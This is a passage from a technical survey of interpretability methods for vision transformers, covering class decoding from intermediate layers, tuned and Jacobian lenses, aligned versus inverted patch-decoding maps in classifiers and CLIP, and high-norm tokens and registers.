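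In the deeper blocks, the best match between a value and a class prototype was closer than in an untrained network, and it peaked higher in the MLPs than in the attention steps. But a value has an effect only if its key responds to the image. For each token, Vilas and colleagues took the five most active keys and checked whether the correct class was among the top five classes of any of the corresponding values. In the early blocks, this happened more often in attention steps than in MLPs. The rate peaked just before the last block for MLPs and in the last block for attention, where the peak was usually higher. Vilas and colleagues conclude that MLPs make strong changes late in the network, while attention makes weaker ones earlier and across more tokens.

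MLP and attention steps also arrive at a class differently. In the MLPs just before the last block, the output's top class matched one favoured by the five most active pairs in 50% to 70% of cases. Attention steps usually showed no such match, so their result came from combining many pairs. Single pairs mattered little in GAP for either kind of step, perhaps because it spreads each class over many values.

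In all the models except GAP, the late MLPs matched the correct class more often on images the model classified correctly than on those it got wrong. This correlation supports a link with performance, but the misclassified images may simply be harder, which would reduce both the matches and the accuracy.

### A gradient map for each block

Vilas and colleagues also used E to build a relevance map for each block:

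1. Choose an image, a block and a class. Apply E to the class token after that block and turn the scores into probabilities.
2. Calculate the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the chosen class's probability.
3. For one attention head in the block, take the derivative of this loss with respect to the weight that the class token gives to each patch.
4. Reverse the sign, so that a positive number means that more attention to the patch would make the class more probable.

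The result is a heatmap for one head in one block. Summing over heads and blocks gives a single map for the whole network.

The formula becomes simple if one leaves out the MLP and normalisation. Let vᵢ be what patch i would add to the class token per unit of attention, e_c the prototype of the chosen class and p_k the current probability of class k. The score of patch i is then

sᵢ = e_c · vᵢ − Σₖ pₖ (eₖ · vᵢ)

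A patch scores positively on a class's map if it would raise that class's score by more than the average increase across all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. One of the paper's example images shows an impala that the model misclassifies as an ibex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class token gives the impala a probability of 0.4 and the ibex 0.6, and that a patch on the animal's side would add 3 to the impala's score and 1 to the ibex's. The weighted average increase is 1.8, so the patch scores 1.2 on the impala map and −0.8 on the ibex map.

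The score measures what additional attention would do, so a patch can score highly even if the class token barely attends to it. Comparing the map with the actual attention weights can show which useful parts of the image the network gave little attention. The loss in the per-block map depends on the result of applying E to the class token at that depth, so a patch can lower the loss without affecting the prediction, for example if a later block cancels its contribution. Chefer's method starts from the final class score, so it accounts for everything that later blocks do.

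Vilas and colleagues compared the summed map with Chefer's in perturbation tests on ViT-B/32, this time removing whole tokens. When they removed the least important tokens first, the area under the accuracy curve was 83.63% for their map and 84.54% for Chefer's (higher is better). When they removed the most important first, the areas were 41.28% and 39.29% (lower is better). Chefer's method did slightly better on both tests, and the new map did significantly better than a random order on both. They could also remove up to 60% of the least important tokens without lowering the model's accuracy, and doing so sometimes raised it. These tests support the summed map but do not validate the separate maps for each block, which are the method's main novelty.

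### Comparison with linear probes

To compare E with ordinary probes, Vilas and colleagues fitted the kind of probe Raghu and colleagues used to every token position and layer of ViT-B/32. In some inner layers, these probes identified the class more accurately than E did. They then removed tokens in order of how highly the probes ranked the correct class. But the probe scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered for the network's decision.

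They take this as evidence that probes can pick up information that plays no part in the classification. That is plausible, and it happens in the invented cat-and-dog network described earlier. But the experiment compares probe scores only with the gradient map, which estimates how a patch would affect the class token, and not with the plain identifiability scores from E. The gradient map's better performance could therefore come from the gradient and not from using E.

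Reading the layers with E is easier, though, because it requires only one pass over the test images and no fitting, whereas this experiment needed a separate probe for each position and layer.

### Whether the layers share a basis

All these readings assume that a class lies along the same direction in the early blocks as at the output. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist discussed how this assumption could fail. Each layer could rotate its vectors arbitrarily, with the next layer adjusted to match. The network would compute the same answers and lose no information, but the output matrix would give nonsense for the intermediate layers.

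The post gives two reasons why this does not usually happen. Each step adds to the existing vector, so a network can easily keep the same basis throughout. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. A single change of size 12 adds 144 to the penalty, while 12 changes of size 1 add 12 in total.

Some language models depart from these tendencies. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input word instead of a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently gave some words a higher probability than the model's final output did.

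They explain the failures as follows. The final vector is the current vector plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. If the later layers add a similar vector on every input, the lens always leaves it out. The spread of the vectors across their dimensions also changes gradually from layer to layer, so the output matrix may misread an earlier layer even after a correction for the missing addition. The tuned lens corrects for both problems:

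TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. A converts the layer's vectors to the last layer's basis, and b stands in for what the later layers would have added. Belrose and colleagues train A and b to reproduce the model's final probabilities while keeping the model fixed.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" found that the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every comparison. To check whether the tuned lens relied on the same features as the model, the paper erased directions one at a time from the vectors at layer 18 of the language model Pythia 410M. Directions that affected the lens most also tended to affect the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The paper tested only language models but suggested that the method would probably work for other kinds of data.

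In an image classifier, however, the tuned lens is close to an ordinary probe. A language model has tens of thousands of vocabulary entries, so A has far fewer parameters than a new output matrix would. With 1,000 classes and tokens of 768 numbers, the gap is much smaller, with 590,592 parameters for a tuned lens and 769,000 for a probe. The main remaining difference is the training target, which is the correct label for a probe and the model's own prediction for a tuned lens. The tuned lens can therefore be used to test whether the model's final prediction can be decoded from a layer, but no longer whether the class is in the form that E can decode directly.

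It also doesn't establish that the network uses the information. In the invented cat-and-dog network, the class token's third number revealed the class after block 4, but no later block responded to it. Because that number predicts the final answer perfectly, a tuned lens at block 4 would learn to read it and would output "cat" long before the network had computed the answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a similar criticism of the tuned lens in language models, that it tends to skip the unstated intermediate steps of a problem and show the final answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also warns that training a lens to match the final output may hide the steps in between.

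The 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a newer correction, the Jacobian lens, which replaces A with the average derivative of the last layer's vector with respect to the current one. In the cat-and-dog network, the third number would not affect the lens's scores if no later block used it. If the MLP in block 7 added the third number to the first, the derivative would include that effect, and a cat's token after block 4, (0.2, 0.2, 1), would score 1.2 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The paper covers only language models, and the results were still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

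For the vision results, the basis objection mainly affects the low scores. A rate of 67% is very unlikely to arise by chance, so many of the last-block tokens do hold the class in the classifier's form. A low score in an early block could mean either that the class is hard to recover there or that it lies along another direction. The probes' higher accuracy at some inner layers suggests that a different direction is at least part of the explanation. The reading is also less reliable in some models. Schaffer and colleagues found classifiers in which the correct class scores higher on the background than on the object.

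### Following the class token

Two later studies applied E only to the class token, so they did not need to assume that a head trained on one kind of token works on another. It is still unclear whether different layers share a basis.

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) ran 5,000 CIFAR-10 images through a 24-block ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet. For each image, they recorded the block after which each of the top five places in the class ranking no longer changed. The places tended to settle in order, with the top class first. The paper suggests that the network works through the ranking as a series of separate tasks. A simple classifier trained on the class token identified the current task 63.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

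However, Lioubashevski and colleagues found a similar though weaker order in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, so the order alone is not evidence of a learned procedure. It may arise partly because the highest scores in a long list tend to be further apart than those just below them, which makes later updates less likely to change their ranking.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the same reading in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* to study how further training changes a ViT-B/16. "Adversarial" here refers to ordinary blur and noise, not to changes designed to fool the network. They fine-tuned the model six times, once for each of three strengths of blur and three of noise, using 10,000 images each time. On new blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original model to 75.3% for the one trained on the strongest blur. Training on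 either blur or noise brought little or no improvement on the other.

When Gao and colleagues applied E to the class token, all the models started with about the same probability for the correct class. In the middle to late layers, the models trained on the strongest corruption tended to give it a higher probability than the others did. The correct class also ranked first at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models than in the original, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise. Each model's average for this layer includes only images on which that model ranked the correct class first at some layer, so the averages for different models can cover different images.

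Gao and colleagues take the earlier appearance to mean that the fine-tuned models can recognise corrupted images sooner. The class may instead have already been readable at those layers in the original model, with fine-tuning only bringing it closer to the form that E reads. Fitting probes to each layer before and after fine-tuning could help decide between these explanations. Fine-tuning would have made the class easier to recover at the earlier layers if the probes also improved there, and would mainly have changed its form if only the readings from E improved.

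## Do patch-decoding maps point at the object?

Vilas and colleagues found that patches on the object showed the correct class earlier and more often than the patches around it. This fits what most people expect of a patch-decoding map, that the "elephant" scores in a photograph of an elephant are highest on the elephant. Schaffer and colleagues tested this expectation on 25 classifiers and on 41 models trained to match images with captions, nearly all of them versions of CLIP. Most of the classifiers scored the correct class higher on the object than around it. A few classifiers of similar accuracy did the reverse, as did all 41 caption-trained models.

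### Two averages and a share

The test needs images with a known outline of the object. For each image, one applies the classification head E to every patch token and keeps only the logit of the true class. S_obj is the average of this score over the tokens on the object, and S_bg is the average over all the others. A token counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline. The summary for a whole model is the share of images in which the object wins:

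A = (images with S_obj > S_bg) / (all images)

Schaffer and colleagues divide the range of A into three equal parts. They call a model aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if A is below 33.3%, and "unexplainable" in between.

A measures how often the object has the higher average, but not by how much. An image with averages of 6 and 5.9 counts the same as one with 6 and 2. A value near 50% can therefore mean that most images are close to a tie, or that the images fall into two groups with clear but opposite results.

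A also differs from class identifiability, which ranks all the classes at one position, because A compares one class's scores across positions. Suppose "elephant" ranks first at every token of an image but scores 6 on the animal and 9 on the sky. Identifiability is then 1, the maximum, at every token, but the map is inverted because the sky scores higher than the animal.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so it needs a different score. Each patch token goes through the projection that normally maps the class token into CLIP's shared image-text space. The score is the cosine similarity between the projected token and the text vector for "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

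The test images came from PartImageNet++, which has 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 406,364 outlines of object parts. The images all belong to ImageNet's training set, according to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026). Most of the classifiers were probably trained on them, so their accuracy is higher here than it would be on new images.

### Patch tokens that training never reaches

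When a model classifies from the class token alone, the patch tokens output by the last block are a poor choice for patch-decoding maps because they don't affect the logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to them is therefore zero, and training adjusts the last block's weights only according to their effect on the class token. For these models, Schaffer and colleagues use the second-to-last block's patch tokens, which still affect the class token.

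They also repeated the test on the last block. Every model stayed in the same regime, although A fell from 98.4% to 88.0% for one version of ViT-B/16 and rose from 2.0% to 14.3% for CLIP-B/16. This is not surprising, since a block only adds to the tokens it receives, so the patch tokens mostly keep their earlier pattern.

For DINOv2 they read the last block, because its head takes the average of the patch tokens along with the class token. They put one patch token at a time in the class token's place and left the average unchanged. With a linear head, the average adds the same amount to the score of every patch in an image, so it can't affect whether the object or the background scores higher. As a check, they also trained new heads that take only the class token. With these heads, A changed by at most 5.1 points, and no DINOv2 model changed regime.

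### Classifiers of equal accuracy and opposite maps

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. The table gives a selection.

| Classifier | A (%) | Accuracy on the same images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4 | 91.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.8 | 93.2 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 94.4 | 92.1 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 70.5 | 82.2 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5 | 92.6 |
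| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1 | 93.2 |
| ViT-B/32 trained with SAM | 14.4 | 89.1 |
| ViT-B/16 trained with SAM | 6.4 | 92.4 |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | 4.1 | 78.9 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 | 90.6 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Registers, which are extra tokens not tied to any patch, had no consistent effect. They lowered A for DINOv2-L/14 but raised it from 75.6% to 96.8% for the larger DINOv2-g/14.

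Size and architecture don't explain the results either. DeiT-S/16 has the same architecture as ViT-S/16, and one version of ViT-S/16, trained on the same ImageNet images with a different recipe, reached 98.4%. The DeiT models share a recipe, but the base model is aligned and the two smaller ones are inverted. These results would have been hard to predict from accuracy, size or training data.

Vilas and colleagues drew their conclusions from models such as ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and MIIL, whose counterparts in this comparison all have A above 97%. Their finding that object patches lead probably holds for that family, but assuming it for a DeiT or a SAM-trained model would be risky.

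The inversion comes from the direction of the tokens, not their length. Length was a possible cause because all four inverted models give the true class negative average scores. Making a token longer makes a negative logit more negative, so object tokens could score lower simply because they are longer. But the inversion remained when Schaffer and colleagues repeated the test with cosine similarity, which ignores length, with A going from 1.4% to 1.3% for DeiT-S/16 and from 6.4% to 8.4% for the SAM-trained ViT-B/16.

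The cosines also suggest that "inverted" covers more than one situation. In DeiT-S/16, the average cosine with the correct class prototype is −0.23 on the object and −0.02 on the background, so the object tokens point away from the prototype and the background tokens are almost at right angles to it. The class information may well be on the object, along a direction to which E gives the wrong sign, and a linear probe could use that direction as easily as any other. The map therefore doesn't show that the class information has moved to the background. In the SAM-trained ViT-B/16, the average cosine is −0.35 on the object and −0.30 on the background, so tokens in both regions point away from the prototype, the object tokens slightly more.

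The early blocks of both ViT-B/16 and a 12-block CLIP model fall in the unexplainable regime. Alignment then grows from block to block in ViT-B/16, while inversion grows in the CLIP model. As with low identifiability scores, the lack of a clear pattern in an early block does not show that class information is missing there.

The overall 63.5% for DINOv2-L/14 partly reflects a mixture of two kinds of image. Schaffer and colleagues split the model's images into animals and everything else. In the second-to-last block, animals were in the inverted regime and other objects in the unexplainable one. In the last block, animals had moved to the unexplainable regime and other objects to the aligned one. Someone who tested the model only on dogs and birds would therefore describe it quite differently from someone who tested it only on furniture.

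### CLIP and its relatives

Among the caption-trained models, A ranged from 1.5% to 22.5%. For CLIP-B/16, A was 2.0%, so the background scored higher than the object in 98% of images.

The inversion could come from the contrastive loss, which compares each image with every caption in the training batch at once. SigLIP, a later variant, scores each image-caption pair separately. The published SigLIP image encoders have no class token, so Schaffer and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 that has one, using 400 million image-caption pairs. Its A of 22.5% was the highest of the group but still inverted. Three CLIP models of the same architecture, trained on the same collection, scored between 5.7% and 9.4%. Comparing each image with the whole batch may therefore strengthen the inversion, but the inversion also occurs without it.

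More training doesn't remove it. For ViT-B/16, A fell from 13.8% in the run with the fewest images and the shortest training to 2.2% in the run with the most images and the longest training. Schaffer and colleagues see this general trend across 29 checkpoints, with small departures in runs with a lower learning rate. The trend is less clear for ViT-L/14. On the smallest dataset, A fell from 12.1% to 2.5% and then rose to 7.0% as training got longer, all at the same learning rate.

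### Objects implanted in noise

Pretrained models differ in many ways at once, so Schaffer and colleagues also trained several hundred small models on artificial data. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 by 8 object pasted in at a random place. Each object belonged to one of 10 or 20 classes, each with its own average pixel pattern. The noise was unrelated to the class. The models had 12 blocks, 100 patch tokens and 24 numbers per token.

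For the contrastive models, each image was paired with a vector instead of a caption, and the same hidden numbers generated both the object in the image and the vector.

The most important setting was the ratio of object to background variation, defined as the square root of the ratio of the object's average variance to the noise's. At a value of 1, the object varies about as much as the noise and is hard to pick out. The noise is much stronger than the object at values well below 1 and much weaker at values well above 1.

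| Object-to-background ratio | Typical classifier | Typical contrastive model |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | aligned | inverted |
| Near 1 | unexplainable | aligned |
| Well above 1 | inverted | inverted |

The contrastive models tended to be unexplainable at values between 1 and either extreme. The classifiers' pattern was sharper with 10 classes than with 20. Both patterns appeared again when Schaffer and colleagues gave each class its own kind of variation and when they cut the contrastive networks to six blocks.

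The ratio affected how likely each regime was but did not determine which one a model ended up in. Schaffer and colleagues trained every configuration from three random starting points (seeds), and in one contrastive configuration each seed ended in a different one of the three regimes. In one classifier configuration, some seeds produced groups of classes with different regimes, much like the animals and non-animals in DINOv2-L/14. Poor training is unlikely to explain these differences, because models trained on the same data performed about equally well, and most classifiers came close to 100% accuracy where the regimes were clearest. The comparison excludes the 11 contrastive runs, out of 243, that never converged.

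These experiments show that a contrastive loss can produce aligned maps and that ordinary classification can produce inverted ones. They help less in explaining particular real models. It isn't clear what the ratio would be for a photograph, whose background is far from random noise and often correlates with the class, as water does with ships. None of the 41 real caption-trained models was in the aligned regime that the small models reached near a ratio of 1.

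### One set of logits, three kinds of map

Different seeds can lead to different maps at similar accuracy, which suggests that the training loss may not determine which map results. Schaffer and colleagues proved this for a toy transformer with a single attention step.

The toy image is a row of N numbers. One of them, at a random position, is the object, and its value follows a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and spread σᵢ that depend on its class i. The others are background, with mean 0 and spread σ. For the number zₙ at position n, define

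ψᵢₙ = zₙ² / 2σ² − (zₙ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²

The quantity exp(ψᵢₙ) is the evidence at position n for class i. Up to a constant, it is how much likelier the value zₙ is for an object of class i than for background. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence over all positions:

vᵢ = Σₙ exp(ψᵢₙ)

logitᵢ = log vᵢ + βᵢ

Here βᵢ is a constant that depends on how common class i is and on its spread. No classifier can achieve a lower average loss on these images. The toy transformer computes exactly these logits in three steps:

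1. Each patch token starts with its own evidence for every class. The class token starts with 0 for every class.
2. All tokens attend equally to all tokens. The weights are set so that attention adds α·vᵢ to every token's number for class i, where α is a freely chosen constant.
3. The head divides the number for class i by α, takes the logarithm and adds βᵢ.

The class token holds 0 + α·vᵢ after the second step, and dividing by α gives vᵢ. The constant has cancelled, so the logits are the same for every α. A patch token holds exp(ψᵢₙ) + α·vᵢ, because it still has its own evidence. Dividing by α gives

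vᵢ + exp(ψᵢₙ) / α

and here α has not cancelled.

In an invented example, an image has an object and two background positions. The evidence for "cat" is 6 at the object and 1 at each background position, so v is 8. The evidence for "dog" is 2, 1 and 1, so v is 4. If β is the same for both classes, the network gives "cat" a probability of 8/12, or 67%, whatever α is. But the "cat" map depends on α. The table shows the values before the logarithm, which doesn't change their order.

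| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 8 | 8.06 | 8.01 |

With α = 1 the map is aligned, with α = −1 it is inverted, and with α = 100 it is almost flat. The theorem extends this to all such images. On average, the object scores higher than the background for any positive α and lower for any α of −1 or below. This holds only on average because a background number can happen to look more like the class than the object does. The difference disappears as α grows in either direction.

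Values of α between −1 and 0 are excluded because they can require the logarithm of a negative number. At α = −0.5, for example, the object patch would have 8 − 12 = −4. Real classification heads are linear and take no logarithm. Schaffer and colleagues show that dropping it leaves the predicted class and the three regimes unchanged for every α except 0. However, dropping it makes the probability wrong. In the example, the logits would be 8 and 4, and the network would give "cat" a probability of 98% instead of the correct 67%.

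The theorem holds because the head only has to work on what attention delivers to the class token. A patch token also contains its own evidence. The head is never applied to this evidence in normal use, so the evidence need not have the sign that would raise the correct logit. In the network with α = −1, the object supplies 6 of the 8 units of evidence behind the "cat" logit but gets the lowest score on the "cat" map. The class can be decoded at the object, and the network uses that information. The map is inverted only because the head, when applied directly to the object's patch tokens, gives their evidence the wrong sign.

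Letting the head read the patch tokens would not necessarily help. In the same example with α = −1, averaging the patches gives (2 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5.33 for "cat" and (2 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.67 for "dog". The "cat" average is still twice the "dog" average, so a network that took the logarithm of these averages would also give "cat" 67% and produce the same inverted map.

This toy model differs considerably from a real one. It has one attention step, a single object position and at least one number per token for every class, whereas ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers per token for 1,000 classes. Training also never reaches the toy model's patch tokens, although the check on the last block makes this less of a concern. The theorem shows that a well-trained transformer need not have aligned maps, but it doesn't explain why DeiT-S/16's maps came out inverted and DeiT-B/16's did not.

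### Inversion as a defect

Researchers had noticed CLIP's inverted maps years earlier and mostly tried to fix them. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the problem in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023). They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the background's average from the object's. On a set of ImageNet images, the difference was −18.8 points for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and −26.5 for a CLIP model built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. The problem therefore isn't confined to vision transformers.

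They blamed the attention step, where the highest-scoring token attended mostly to regions with different content. Their fix compares value vectors with each other instead of comparing queries with keys, so each token takes information mainly from tokens like itself. On another dataset, making this change only in the last layer raised the contrast from −16.7 to 29.1 points without retraining.

*Grounding Everything* (Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) found that comparing queries with queries or keys with keys works about as well. The operation pulls similar tokens into clusters, which tend to follow objects. With the paper's full method, the overlap between the maps and the true outlines on the VOC images rose from 10.4% to 45.1%.

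*ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a different source, the part of the signal that the last block carries forward. Maps were made from this part, from what the block's attention step adds, and from the sum of the two. On a dataset of everyday scenes, overlap with the true regions was 4.4% for the sum, 11.6% for the attention output alone and close to zero for the part carried forward. This resembles the toy network, where the patch's own content causes the inversion. The resemblance is limited, though, because removing that content from the toy network would leave every patch with the same score.

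Other work assumes the inversion and uses it to choose which patch tokens to drop. Models that answer questions about images often pass hundreds of CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, so dropping some saves computation. *CLIP Tricks You* (Lee and Choi, 2026) ranked 576 patch tokens by similarity to a phrase describing an object and found the object's own tokens near the bottom. Its method keeps a third of the tokens, made up of the lowest-ranked ones and some for context, and retains about 90% of the full model's performance at outlining objects. In *AnchorPrune* (2026), reversing the ranking when only 32 tokens were kept raised the score from 74.2 to 85.3 on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in the image. The score on a test of reading text in images barely changed (53.7 to 54.2). The paper does not claim that CLIP's similarity is inverted in general.

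Lee and Choi attribute the inversion to training that matches only two vectors, the class token for the image and the end token for the text. A patch token receives training signal in proportion to the attention it gets from the class token, and they argue that object patches get little attention. This account fits CLIP, but the class-token classifiers also train their patch tokens only through the class token, and most of their maps are aligned rather than inverted.

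Schaffer and colleagues reply that all the repairs assume CLIP's maps should be aligned, when there is no apparent reason why they should be. They suggest that the inversion may be a by-product of the task and not something to fix.

An inverted map is useless for outlining objects, and the gains in overlap justify the repairs for that purpose. The repaired maps are weaker evidence of how CLIP works, because changing the last block's attention produces tokens that the original network never computes. A higher overlap with the outlines shows only that one can recover the object's location from CLIP's weights.

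Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that something is wrong in ordinary classifiers too. They score each patch by its cosine similarity to the class token and check whether the top patch lies inside a box around the object. The top patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 41.5% when registers were added, and 68.4% for a ResNet. They attribute this to "lazy aggregation", in which a transformer trained only on labels for whole images spreads information about the object into the many background tokens and builds its summary from those.

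This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 98% that most supervised models reached in the other test, because the two tests compare the patches with different vectors. A class prototype represents one class, while the class token may also contain much about the scene, which background patches share. One test also uses a single top patch, while the other uses averages.

Shi and colleagues also masked patches in the input. Accuracy held up when they removed as many as 70% of the patches, highest-scoring first, but fell by up to 60% when they removed the lowest-scoring first. Accuracy therefore depended far more on the image content at the low-scoring positions. In a smaller model, limiting attention to small windows in every layer raised the share of images whose top patch fell inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but cut accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

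### Relevance maps of the same model

Schaffer and colleagues tested only maps that apply the head directly to the patch tokens, and left gradient-based methods to later work. The earlier comparison by Li and colleagues includes some gradient-based methods for CLIP's ViT-B/16. On the ImageNet images where the patch-decoding map had a contrast of −18.8 points, Grad-CAM's contrast was also negative, at −11.1. Two relevance methods had positive contrasts: a partial form of layer-wise relevance propagation, at 10.3, and Bi-Modal, a method for models that combine images and text, at 6.8. The toy network with α = −1 would give the same disagreement, since its object patch provides most of the evidence for "cat" but has the lowest decoded score.

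## Patch tokens that no longer describe their own patch

Heatmaps and plots of single patches label a deep token by the patch it started from. The token is guaranteed to describe that patch only at the input, because attention brings in information from other patches and the architecture doesn't force a token to keep its original information.

### Mixing in the last layer

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* that patch tokens describe their own patches well through most of a ViT-B/16, but not in the last block. They looked at individual numbers among the 3,072 that each MLP computes for every token. One number in layer 5 responds to gravel. On a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, it was active at the gravel patches and inactive on the lizard. Another, in the last layer, responds to shopping carts and was active almost evenly across the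 whole image.

To test this more widely, they took the images that activated each number most strongly and blacked out every patch where it was inactive. They then blacked out a growing share of the active patches. If tokens respond to their own patches, blacking out 30% of the active patches should remove about 30% of the activity. Activity fell this way in every layer except the last.

They also applied the classification head E, which was trained on the class token, to each of the last layer's patch tokens separately, without refitting it. Averaged over positions, E classified 75.75% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Its accuracy was 80.16% at the best position and 84.20% on the class token.

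Another experiment cut the class token off from the patches for the first 11 blocks. Before block 12, it inserted a class token computed without any image, so the token was the same for every photograph. The network still classified 78.61% of the images correctly. One block is therefore enough to collect most of the information needed for classification, although this doesn't show that the intact network collects it that late.

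Ghiasi and colleagues' accuracies support the claim that most tokens contain the class in the classifier's form after the last layer, but not their stronger conclusion that all tokens contain roughly the same information. A token could contain the class and still keep details of its own patch. When Schaffer and colleagues read the last block of a ViT-B/16, the object still scored higher than the background in 88.0% of images, so the tokens cannot be identical. Local detail would also help explain why Raghu and colleagues' probes did poorly on such tokens, because ten training images per class may be too few to separate the class from everything else in the token.

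### High-norm tokens

Some tokens stop describing their own patch much earlier. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) came across them because LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, worked well with DINO's features but poorly with DINOv2's. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots, often in plain background. The tokens at these spots had about ten times the norm (vector length) of the others.

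In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 blocks, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but a small separate group had much higher norms. Darcet and colleagues set the cut-off at 150, which selected 2.37% of the tokens, or about six in an image of 256 patches. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15. They appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. At the input, their patches closely resembled the neighbouring patches, as patches of clear sky do, so the network could overwrite these tokens without losing much information.

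To find out what these tokens contained, the researchers fitted linear probes to single tokens.

| Probe | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Pixels of the original patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

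High-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. They hold slightly more of this whole-image information than other patch tokens on ImageNet, and far more on images of aircraft and cars. A patch of sky reveals almost nothing about the type of aircraft, so most of this information must have come from other patches.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on more models and confirmed much of this, but not the link with model size. It found high-norm tokens in small versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III. In two such models, probes on high-norm tokens beat probes on ordinary ones by about 10 percentage points on ImageNet. The gap was only 1.4 points in DINOv2-small, which has no distinct high-norm group. In PVT, a design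 that shrinks the grid of tokens as it goes deeper, high-norm tokens scored 63.5% and ordinary ones 69.3%, so a large norm is not a reliable sign of image-wide information in every architecture.

### How the tokens form

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the affected positions. For each of these neurons, they copied its highest activation to positions they chose and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high-norm tokens then appeared at the chosen positions, even when those positions formed the shape of a heart.

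The network needs the activity in these tokens, but that activity can be moved out of the image patches. When Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off everywhere, the model's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%. When they moved the activity in DINOv2 to a blank token added outside the image, accuracy stayed at 86.3%.

Part of the cause lies earlier in the network. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) tracked the affected patches through DINOv2-large on 100 images. Around layers 13 to 15, the patches attended unusually strongly to the class token. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to attend heavily to them around layers 18 to 20.

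Ma and colleagues then stopped all patches from attending to the class token. The average norm of the affected tokens fell from 523 to 124, while that of ordinary background tokens fell only from 54 to 49. Attending to the class token is therefore a substantial cause of their high norms, but probably not the only one, since their average norm was still more than twice that of the background tokens.

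They also note that norms in this model drop sharply in the final block. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the output and saw a bright attention spot in DINOv2-large with no matching high-norm token, which they took as evidence that high attention and high norm are different things. That may be true in general, but in this model the token's norm may have been higher one block earlier.

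The effect of removing these tokens depends on the layer. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports two or three high-norm tokens per image in a CLIP ViT-L/14. When the researchers masked these tokens in the middle layers, others grew to take their place, one after another. But when they replaced the tokens with nearby ordinary ones in the final layers, the model ranked the right image first for 37.5% of COCO captions, up from 35.3%. Together with the drop in accuracy that Jiang and colleagues saw, this suggests that the tokens are necessary in the middle layers but slightly harmful in the final ones.

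### What registers changed

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the network somewhere else to store this information. They trained models with a few registers, extra tokens that the model discards at the output, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In a test with a single register, a probe on that register identified the type of aircraft 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.3% for high-norm tokens in the same kind of model without registers. Ordinary patch tokens hardly changed.

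Adding registers raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but it raised LOST's success rate with DINOv2 features from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs. With OpenCLIP features, LOST's success rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Registers have since become common, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four by default.

Registers contain information about more than the image's class. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a separate network to rebuild images from DINOv2's tokens. From four registers alone, it recovered some colour and texture but little of the objects. They then kept an image's patch tokens fixed and swapped in the registers from a recoloured copy, which shifted the rebuilt image towards the new colours. This shows that a separate network can read colour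 from the registers, but not that DINOv2 uses that information.

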